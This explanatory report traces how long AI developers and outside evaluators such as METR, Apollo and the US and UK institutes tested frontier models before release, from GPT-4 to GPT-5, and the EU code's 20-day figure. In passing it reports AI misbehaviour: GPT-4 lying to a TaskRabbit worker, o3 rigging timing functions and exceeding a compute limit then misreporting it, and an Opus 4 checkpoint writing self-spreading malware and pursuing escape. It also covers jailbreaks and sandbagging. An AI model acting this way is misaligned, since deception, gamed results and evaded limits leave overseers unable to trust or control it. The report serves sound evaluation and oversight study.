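OpenAI used what the experts found to retrain GPT-4. In one of its main techniques, the rule-based reward model, a copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to sort the model's answers to user requests into categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or harmful content. OpenAI turned these grades into rewards during fine-tuning, so that GPT-4 learned to refuse dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones that looked similar. To reduce invented facts, OpenAI had GPT-4 list the false claims in its own answers, rewrite the answers without them and check again, up to five times. It then used the original and corrected answers together as a training example.

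In OpenAI's own tests, the finished model complied with requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. On a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit abusive text, 0.73% of its outputs were toxic, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI still called its models "quite brittle" after this training and published prompts that got past the safeguards. Because these figures compare the finished model with an older one, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the first month of work and how much from the last.

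OpenAI's staff ran their adversarial test of GPT-4's launch version on Friday 10 March, four days before the release. This was probably a final check, since they had already tested several similar versions. Still, by this measure, developers do not seem to have been more patient in GPT-4's time. In 2026, SecureBio, an outside tester, got the updated launch candidates of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days before release.

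The one claim that the length of GPT-4's testing made a difference comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report that testers found a dangerous capability only about two months into their work. The report relies on an unnamed tester and does not identify the capability or say when the two months began. If it is right, an evaluator with two or three weeks would have needed better methods to find the same thing. Later evaluators often had better methods, because many of their tools date from this period. OpenAI, for example, built automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and other illicit advice so that it could compare checkpoints more quickly. Some of GPT-4's testing time therefore went into tools that could be reused on later models, and a later test can be shorter without being proportionally less thorough.

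OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on part of a coding benchmark before training ended, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were mostly accurate, but OpenAI said some capabilities remained hard to predict. Those capabilities still had to be tested on the finished model.

### The ARC Evals tests

The best-known outside test of GPT-4 came from ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team later became independent under the name METR. It tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, meaning copy itself to new servers, earn money to pay for them and avoid being shut down, without human help.

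A language model only produces text, so the team wrote a program that turned GPT-4 into an agent. The program gave the model a goal and a list of commands, ran each command it chose on a cloud server, and added the result to the model's next input. The model could also pass parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes said the team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its web browser and followed instructions such as clicking on a link. Sometimes a person also picked the best of several proposed actions, or corrected mistakes that fine-tuning would probably remove.

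In a famous exchange from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The team still found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own.

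According to the system card, this result was limited because ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version before release. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems, both weak points of the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that no one could reliably judge the model until ARC had tested the deployed version and done its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 before ARC had done either.

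METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. The work was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release. METR also said that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. No public document gives the dates of its access, so the most cited outside test of 2023 cannot be included in a comparison of how long outside testers had access.

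Later in 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested the released model in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four agents and gave each 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack. Two agents used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 14 March, one used the pre-release version, and one used Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The pre-release agent ran in the same program as one of the agents using the released GPT-4, so the two versions could be compared directly.

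All four agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing test, one agent researched the wrong person with the target's name and based its email on that person's life. The team was measuring ability, so when a model refused, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue. This happened ten times in the phishing run, about 6% of the agent's actions.

These results support ARC's earlier judgement and suggest that testing without the final version did not lead it to the wrong answer. But they came after the model's public release, and they leave the question of fine-tuning open. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could produce much more competent agents. They also thought their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless someone ran further tests during pre-training. Barnes argued in her interview that a developer should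 have to pass a safety evaluation before it builds a much larger model, since use inside the company or by early customers could be almost as risky as a full release. If she is right, testing that begins only after training begins too late, however long the developer waits before release.

### The preview in Bing

Some members of the public used GPT-4 before OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had opened a limited preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot five weeks earlier, on 7 February, admitting people from a waiting list. On the day of GPT-4's release, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on a version of the model customised for search.

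They found problems quickly. In long conversations the chatbot became hostile or erratic, and on 17 February Microsoft limited each session to five exchanges. OpenAI's red team had been working on GPT-4 for months by then. The episode shows that a long test of one version reveals little about another that a partner has adapted, but it does not prove that OpenAI's testing failed. The red team may well have seen similar behaviour in its own versions, and Microsoft's version had different instructions and safeguards.

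In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the Indian trial had used the model, then acknowledged that small trials had mixed in some results from an early version of what became GPT-4. How many people saw those results, and for how long, is unknown.

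OpenAI and Microsoft had 160 to 190 days, or roughly five to six months, from the end of GPT-4's pre-training to the Bing preview. OpenAI's "six months" is a fair description of its work on its own product, but it overstates the time before anyone outside the companies and their testers could use GPT-4.

### Claude, and whether GPT-4 was typical

Anthropic released its first Claude on the same day as GPT-4, after a longer wait. The company has said that it finished training the first version in spring 2022, which would be nine and a half to twelve and a half months before release. It said it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to push the competition forward, and it changed course when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. The wait was therefore due more to this decision than to testing, though partners such as Notion and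 Quora used Claude in a closed trial during the last few months.

Claude 2 followed in July 2023, 17 weeks after the first Claude. ARC Evals tested it before release, on the same informal terms as GPT-4. Anthropic later wrote that it had needed to provide significant science and engineering support. Part of the difficulty seems to have been keeping the model available to the testers while Anthropic rebuilt the systems that ran it. Neither Anthropic nor METR has published the access window or the working time, and miclchen's list has no entry for an Anthropic model before February 2025.

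GPT-4 is therefore the only model of 2022–2023 with even a rough timeline, and it was unusual. It was the first new GPT generation in almost three years, and OpenAI and its testers were inventing many of the methods as they went. OpenAI also says it took longer partly to avoid speeding up a race. Claude's longer wait shows that GPT-4 was not the only model held for months. Neither case shows what developers did with ordinary upgrades, such as the versions of GPT-3.5 that came out while GPT-4 was in testing.

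The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of the Financial Times report, gives the best-known comparison, which is six months of testing for GPT-4 against days for o3. The six months is the time OpenAI had between the end of pre-training and release, while the days are the time testers had with the model. A like-for-like comparison would need either the time that one red-teamer or ARC Evals had with GPT-4, or the time between the end of pre-training and release for o3. OpenAI has published neither.

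## 2024: from months of red-teaming to days of access

Several developers and evaluators published how long they tested the models of 2024. The longest period was for OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-4o, which included nine or ten weeks before the model's launch in May. The shortest was for METR's six-day test of OpenAI's o1-preview in September. These figures cover different kinds of work, so they don't show that testing time fell that far in four months. METR had no access to GPT-4o before its launch.

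### Little outside access in the spring

In November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit, British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release. UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was to do much of this testing. In February 2024 China Daily, citing the Financial Times, reported that people close to the companies were urging the institute to speed up. They also said its findings did not legally oblige anyone to change or delay a product. A government spokesperson said testing was already under way.

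UK AISI wrote that spring that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, but did not name it. Its other exercise, in April, covered models already public. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, cited a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. If both accounts are right, the unnamed model was Google's. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* also said that three of four major developers had withheld access, but it cited recent reporting, so it probably adds no independent evidence.

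A May 2024 survey of developers' public statements also covered private evaluators. It concluded that METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. The only recent case it found of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release was Google DeepMind's limited sharing with UK AISI. The author later added the outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro, after initially missing them. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a dated list on its website, fits the finding about METR, with no entry between 17 March 2023 and 7 August 2024. But the list is not a full record of access, since it omits Claude 2.

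People disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a committee of British MPs regarded refusals as a breach of the summit agreement and wanted the next government to identify the developers responsible. According to the May survey, the companies had probably made no such promise, because the summit's session on safety testing had produced no specific commitments.

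### Gemini 1.5 Pro: "a number of weeks"

Google gave outside groups black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro "for a number of weeks", according to its technical report, as quoted by miclchen. The groups could use the model through a chat window or their own programs, and they could turn its safety filters down or off. Google paid them but did not identify them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessments of AI companies, notes that Google DeepMind often mentions such assessments without naming who carried them out.

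Some groups tested full-time, while others spent one to three days a week on it. If the access window was four weeks, one group could have worked for 20 days and another for four.

It is also unclear how much of this testing came before release. Google announced the model in February and at first offered it only to a limited group of developers and business customers. The wider release came on 14 May, according to Epoch AI's list. Without start and end dates for the testing, there is no way to tell whether the testers finished before the first customers got access.

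### GPT-4o: ten weeks, one week and none

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model can take in and produce speech as well as text, but OpenAI held back the speech features at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, almost three months later. It describes more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries who had access to successive snapshots of the model from early March to late June.

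The red-teaming had four phases. Ten people first tested early checkpoints in single-exchange conversations. Thirty then tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 tested later checkpoints and launch candidates. In the last phase, 65 people spoke with near-final versions in real time through the iPhone app. These numbers add up to 170, so some people probably took part more than once. OpenAI did not date the phases, so outsiders cannot tell which were complete by 13 May.

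If "early March" means the first ten days of the month, the programme had run for 64 to 73 days by the launch. Every phase tested spoken output, which customers did not get in May, so the six weeks of red-teaming after the launch were still pre-release testing for the voice features. OpenAI reported no risks from the text and image features released in May beyond those it had already described for earlier models.

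OpenAI tested separately for catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework, which then covered cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed these tests into a single week to meet the May launch date. Three anonymous people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One of them said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

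The one-week figure is more reliable than most leaked ones because OpenAI confirmed it, though the company and its critics disagreed about whether a week was enough. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that the tests took place within one week. He called this enough time but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams, and said that it would allow more time in future.

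The team had prepared for the short schedule. In April it agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. It began dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time. The week therefore covers only the testing of the launch model, not the preparation. It probably corresponds to the "final sweep" in the system card, which also mentions tests throughout training.

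The card does not show what OpenAI knew on 13 May. One study in the card measured how far the model's voice could shift the political opinions of more than 3,800 people, and researchers surveyed them again a week later. OpenAI could not have done both within the one week of tests, though it did not need to before releasing a model without voice. The published results rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, just above the threshold, and "low" in the other three categories. Under the framework, OpenAI could not have deployed a model rated "high" until safeguards had brought the risk down to medium.

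METR and Apollo Research tested GPT-4o only after its launch, so the lead from access to release was zero for both. METR ran the model as an agent on 77 tasks from 30 families, though OpenAI's system card gives 86 tasks from 31 families for the same evaluation. METR found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4. Apollo used 14 tasks to check whether the model could reason about itself and deceive others. It thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning working around human oversight to pursue a goal. METR lists its GPT-4o test as a "partnership" evaluation, so that label does not show that a test came before release.

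### METR's twelve and six days with o1-mini and o1-preview

OpenAI's next major models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, were its first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. METR published the exact dates of its access to both models, and miclchen reproduces those dates.

| | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| METR gets access | Wednesday 28 August | Tuesday 3 September |
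| METR ends its tests | Monday 9 September | Monday 9 September |
| Access to end of tests, calendar days | 12 | 6 |
| Access to end of tests, weekdays | 8 | 4 |
| Access to release on Thursday 12 September, calendar days | 15 | 9 |

The weekday count for o1-mini includes Labor Day, a US public holiday. Even the longer window was less than half the 20 business days that the EU's code later described as appropriate.

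METR ran the models on two sets of tasks, one for general autonomy and one for AI research and development. Like ARC Evals with GPT-4, it had to connect each model to a scaffold, a program that lets the model act as an agent. Scores rose substantially after METR made a few changes to the scaffold, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

METR concluded that neither model exceeded the best public model it had tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. It cited their strong reasoning and planning, the gains from so little work on the scaffold, and the failures it had not had time to fix. Although completing a task proves that a model can do it, a failure may be the fault of the model or the scaffold, and telling which takes repeated attempts. With another two weeks, METR might have raised the scores, or it might have tried and failed,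 which would have made the low scores more convincing.

The short window mattered more than it would have for an ordinary upgrade because the o1 models were a new type, and METR's existing agents did not suit them well. After the release, outside developers improved o1-preview's coding results with better scaffolds, which gave METR's caution some support. A METR researcher described the gains as substantial, though not groundbreaking.

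METR also tested an earlier checkpoint of the full o1 model, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. METR did not publish the dates of its access. It attributed about 70% of the failures to potentially spurious causes. A METR researcher cautioned that this category was broad, and that with earlier models a small amount of work had fixed only about half of such failures. METR published its full report on o1 on 31 January 2025, 57 days after the release, whereas its report on o1-preview had come out on the day that model launched.

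### The first joint tests by government institutes

By the summer, UK AISI had access to more than one company's models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In late August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with UK AISI's American counterpart, US AISI, which the government later renamed CAISI.

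In November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their first results from parallel pre-release tests of the same model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (MLex, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results*, 2024). They shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October, and published their report four weeks after the release, on 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The report describes their access only as a "limited period", without a start date or length. Its methods section gives the release date as 10 October, which is almost certainly a mistake because the model's identifier ends in 20241022.

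The institutes described how they used the time. They ran early versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks, checked the results for signs that the setup was limiting the model, and adjusted the prompts and environments. They then ran the full tests, reviewed the results and wrote the report. They expected real users to find more ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards, and said that a longer test would support firmer conclusions.

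A short test was enough to reveal weak safeguards. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that housed US AISI, publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards) in most cases defeated the safeguards of the version US AISI tested. UK AISI also routinely got past the safeguards, using public and private methods. On 40 public hacking challenges, the model solved 32.5%, one challenge fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%.

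The institutes had more trouble with o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe an early version that often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. Staff adapted their agents and ran the full set of tests, then made more changes to fix the remaining problems and ran the full set again. In US AISI's hacking test alone, each of four models made ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt, or as many as 40,000 messages per model. Experts from the institute and two other US agencies then reviewed transcripts of the attempts.

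The model solved 45% of those challenges in at least one of its ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On UK AISI's own hacking tasks, it did no better than the best earlier model. The institutes warned that a version with better tool use might score higher on many of the tests. The version they tested also lacked the full set of safeguards planned for release, and their o1 report has no results on safeguards. The institutes again gave no access dates.

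Outside access had widened considerably by December. Politico reported that, as of the spring, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shared an unreleased model with UK AISI. By the end of the year, both had given models to the British and American institutes before release. METR had also returned to pre-release work with OpenAI, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names METR as an independent assessor of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside access to unreleased models has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

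### Two kinds of testing period

The periods published for 2024 mix long red-teaming programmes with short evaluations of a near-final model.

| Model and testers | What the period covers | Length before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, outside red-teamers | A programme over many checkpoints | 64 to 73 days |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, outside groups | Access to one checkpoint | "A number of weeks", perhaps partly after the first preview |
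| GPT-4o, OpenAI's staff | Catastrophic-risk tests of the launch model | One week |
| GPT-4o, METR and Apollo Research | Tests after the launch | None |
| o1-mini, METR | Access until the end of tests | 12 days |
| o1-preview, METR | Access until the end of tests | 6 days |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, US AISI and UK AISI | Access to a pre-release version | Not published |

According to an estimate in the May 2024 survey, each red-teamer typically spends only around ten hours on a model. At that rate, 100 red-teamers would have spent about 1,000 hours on GPT-4o, the equivalent of five people working full-time for five weeks. The programme took longer mostly because each phase had to wait for OpenAI to improve the model or its safeguards.

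An evaluator such as METR brings tests it has already built, which the survey estimated took about 10,000 hours of work. It therefore needs less time with each new model, but it usually wants a near-final version, which exists only shortly before launch. Short windows also suit developers, for reasons that Charnock and colleagues say include keeping to release deadlines and not committing staff for long. Longer windows require more supervision from the company.

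The drop from ten weeks to six days compares two different kinds of testing period, OpenAI's outside red-teaming before launch and METR's access before release. The red-teaming did get shorter, from up to about seven months for GPT-4 to about ten weeks for GPT-4o, although text and image risks were less new the second time. METR's access got longer, from none for GPT-4o to 12 and 6 days for the o1 models. Those two windows are the only ones from 2024 in miclchen's list with exact start and end dates, so any comparison with later years starts from one evaluator's work on two models that OpenAI launched together.

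## January to June 2025: test windows of one to three weeks

METR had 12 days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview in September 2024. In the first half of 2025 it tested three more releases for one to three weeks each. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 to outside testers but did not publish how long they had it.

| Models | Release in 2025 | Outside tester | Published length | What the figure measures |
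|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | METR | "A single week" for most of the work | Working time |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February | METR | 7 days | Access window, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or "three weeks" (METR) | Probably working time |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May | Apollo Research, US AISI and UK AISI (Opus 4 only) | None | |

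### A week with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

According to the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR had an earlier checkpoint of the model for seven days and ran "quick experiments" on its tasks for general autonomy and AI research. METR used an agent scaffold optimised for o1. Its scores for o1-preview and o1-mini had risen considerably after a few scaffold changes, so the o1 scaffold may have made GPT-4.5 look weaker than it was.

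GPT-4.5 scored between GPT-4o and o1. METR put its time horizon at about 30 minutes, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long.

OpenAI also gave METR some of its own test results, with explanations, and METR's findings were in line with them. METR said this made its conclusions more robust and called checking developers' results a promising direction for outside evaluators. This is a sensible way to use a short test window, but if the company and the evaluator both fail to bring out a model's full abilities, their results will agree and still be too low.

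OpenAI wrote in the card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, although it was the company's largest language model. The model did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of the tests for dangerous capabilities. The seven days are therefore weak evidence of how much time OpenAI gave outsiders with its most capable models.

METR did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to a METR statement quoted by miclchen. The quotation does not include the dates of that week, but Anthropic released the model three days before GPT-4.5 came out, so METR may have been testing both at once, with only part of its staff on each.

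### Fifteen days or three weeks with o3

OpenAI (2025) wrote in the joint system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". The simplest explanation is that both figures refer to three working weeks, which contain 15 weekdays. OpenAI may instead have counted calendar days of testing, and METR may have included some preparation or writing. The work began no later than 1 April if it lasted 15 calendar days, and no later than 26 March if it lasted three full weeks, assuming it ended by the release. Either way, METR had more time than it had with o1-mini.

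METR found time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both were higher than for any other public model and higher than METR had projected from earlier trends. METR had updated its tasks since its previous work, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 30 minutes for GPT-4.5.

METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one task, the model had to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, it tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an impossibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as zero. If nobody had noticed, these runs would have counted as outstanding results. Charnock and colleagues argue that extra time also makes evaluators less likely to overstate what a model can do, because they can rerun tests.

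METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, in remarks reproduced in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a digest of a TechCrunch article. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. Its figures for o3 are therefore best read as a minimum, as its figures for the o1 models were.

A longer test would not have closed all the gaps. METR thinks that testing a fully trained model can support only limited assurances about safety, and it would like to test models during development as well. It also worried about sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but said that it might not be visible there and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

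Four other organisations tested the two models before release. Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs, a security company, tested hacking skills. US AISI tested cyber and biological capabilities. UK AISI tested the same capabilities, along with autonomy and an early version of the safeguards.

In one test, Apollo gave the model 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. OpenAI did not give dates or durations for any of this work.

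### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, and its *System Card* (2025) covers both. US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Opus 4 before release for risks from weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic gave no dates for these tests and did not mention any testing of Sonnet 4 by the institutes.

The window of less than a week that Charnock and colleagues cite is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released four months after Claude Sonnet 4. Miclchen's list has no entry for either Claude 4 model.

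Apollo tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4 and said it deceived strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs, the model tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour itself. It attributed most of it to the checkpoint's willingness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. It then made several rounds of changes, including restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Anthropic reported that the final model was about as cautious as its predecessors. Apollo's early test gave Anthropic a serious warning while it could still act, but the test did not cover the model that customers got.

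Anthropic's own testing does not have a clear starting date. The company tested several checkpoints of both models during training, including versions not trained to refuse harmful requests, and then the release candidates. It generally ran every test on every checkpoint. To decide which safeguards a model needed, it considered the release candidates' capabilities and the trends during training, and its report to decision-makers included every checkpoint's scores.

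The card nonetheless contains signs that time was short at the end:

- Anthropic left out one of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark, citing "infrastructural and timing constraints".
- In tests, Opus 4 usually carried on with an attempt to escape from Anthropic's servers once it believed that it had already started one. Anthropic added a targeted fix only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. The company did not see an immediate threat because it trusted its security measures.
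- Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and could not rule out that further testing would show it had. It released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The third item shows that a developer can respond to an unfinished evaluation without delaying the launch. Whether that is enough depends on how well the safeguards work, which also has to be tested.

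### The Financial Times report of 11 April 2025

Five days before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testing groups "just days" to evaluate new models. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) identifies them as OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said such evaluations would normally take several months. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week.

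Newsletters also carried the "months to days" version, including Semafor's, in a short summary titled *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). According to the original article, some testers thought the new pace was dangerous. One of them, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. The sources attributed the rush to competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

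OpenAI replied in the article, partly through Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems. The following week, a spokesperson answered further questions from Obsolete, an AI newsletter. The replies in the table come from The Decoder, City AM and Obsolete.

| Claim in the article | OpenAI's reply | What the published documents support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and outside testers got "just days" instead of months | It had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness | Plausible for some testers, but METR had 15 days with o3 and had not had months before |
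| GPT-4 got six months of testing and o3 got days | Automated tests had made the work more efficient | Left open, because the two figures measure different things |
| OpenAI ran its promised tests on fine-tuned models only for older, weaker models | No standard requires fine-tuning, and it follows best practice and publishes its methods | Largely supported |
| Testers worked on checkpoints, not on the final model | The checkpoints were nearly identical to the final model | Confirmed for METR, but OpenAI also tested the launched version of GPT-4.5 |
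| Testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources | Its practices remained "really rigorous", and talk of reduced testing was not "very fair" | Left open |

METR's 15 days and the article's "just days" can both be true, because OpenAI wrote that outside assessors got early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. An assessor could have spent two weeks on an early checkpoint and only a few days on a launch candidate. Nobody has published how long Apollo, Pattern Labs, the two government institutes or OpenAI's own staff had. OpenAI had confirmed in 2024 that it ran its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o within one week, so a week or less would not have been new for its staff.

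The article's baseline of "several months" is harder to defend as a description of outside testing in general. It fits the outside experts who red-teamed GPT-4 and GPT-4o in successive rounds, but not METR, whose longest documented window in 2024 was 12 days. An outsider who had worked on one of those long programmes and then got a few days with o3 would have seen their testing time fall sharply, while METR's grew between o1 and o3.

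GPT-4's six months also covered OpenAI's own work on the model, so they are not comparable with o3's days of testing. OpenAI showed o3 to the public on 20 December 2024, 117 days before its release, so some version of the model had existed for almost four months. The released version may have been quite different from the one demonstrated. Still, if OpenAI had described o3 as it described GPT-4, it could probably have claimed several months.

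The claim about fine-tuning is the best supported. Evaluators fine-tune a model on material from a dangerous field to find abilities that ordinary prompting misses, which takes custom data, outside experts and time. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, mentioned a fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI listed custom scaffolds and prompting among its methods but not fine-tuning, and warned that fine-tuning might reveal greater abilities than its tests had found.

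A few days after the article, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see an update, but he accused the company of quietly dropping an earlier promise to test models fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering. If he read the change correctly, the new policy made official the practice that the newspaper's sources had complained about. In its reply, OpenAI disputed only that it was required to do more, not the practice itself.

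OpenAI's system cards confirm that METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and that outside red-teamers tested the image features of o3 and o4-mini on near-final versions. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the differences were tiny, which outsiders can't check without testing both versions. For GPT-4.5, the company ran its automated tests throughout training and again on the model it launched.

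Apollo's experience with Opus 4 shows how much a model can change between a checkpoint and its release, though it concerns a different company and a deliberately early version. Testing a checkpoint can help find problems in time to fix them, but it is weak evidence that the released model is safe unless someone repeats the important tests on the final version.

Whether testing became less thorough depends partly on what automated tests can replace. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 with prompts from recent red-teaming of o3-mini and of deep research, its web research tool, instead of hiring people to attack the model directly. In the model's system card, OpenAI justified this by saying that no model had yet come close to a perfect score on those prompts.

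GPT-4.5 responded safely to 51% of the prompts that red-teamers had written against o3-mini, about the same as GPT-4o's 50%. On the set from deep research, it responded safely to 46%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for o1. A test that reuses prompts can run on every checkpoint and takes far less calendar time than the ten weeks of red-teaming before GPT-4o's launch. It also makes models easier to compare. But it contains only attacks that worked on other models, so it cannot find a weakness that is new in GPT-4.5. OpenAI still used human testers for o3 and o4-mini. They looked at anonymous answers from several models side by side and judged which was the least safe.

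The eight sources may each have seen only part of the testing. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the company kept information about safety procedures so closely guarded that staff could not tell what it had promised or who was doing the work. People in that position can reliably report how many days their own team got, but they are less reliable on how thorough the whole programme was. OpenAI could have addressed that question with dates but offered only general assurances.

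## July 2025 to May 2026: a four-week standard and one-week windows

OpenAI gave no dates when it answered the Financial Times in April 2025. Dates would not have settled the argument, because no law or industry standard seems to have set a minimum length for safety tests at that time. The first such minimum came on 10 July 2025, when the European Commission published a code of practice that treats 20 business days (four working weeks) as suitable for most tests. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5 the same day.

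METR had access to GPT-5 for close to that long. The other testing windows that developers and evaluators published for models released up to May 2026 lasted between three working days and two weeks.

### The wording of the 20-day standard

The four-week figure comes from Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which lists what developers should give the teams that test their models. One item is time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests, as appropriate for the risk, the method and the method's novelty. The appendix adds, as an example, that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

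The Code gives 20 business days as an example, so a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less time. The words "at least" and "most" mean that some tests need more. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code requires 20 business days for most evaluations, which is firmer than the Code's own wording.

The period is closest to an evaluator's working time. It runs from designing a test to analysing the results, so it may end well before release. Its start is less clear, because a team can design a test before it has the model, and a developer could count that preparation towards the 20 days. Appendix 3.4 also has no rule on how close the tested version must be to the one customers get.

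Other parts of the Code help explain why testing might take four weeks. Its examples of rigorous work include large samples, repeated runs with different prompts and safeguards, and close reading of the model's transcripts. Evaluators also have to draw out as much of the model's ability as a capable attacker could, and the Code suggests fine-tuning as one way to do this. In April 2025, three months before the Code appeared, OpenAI had defended its limited use of fine-tuning by saying that no standard required it.

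### Who has to follow it

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced models in capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

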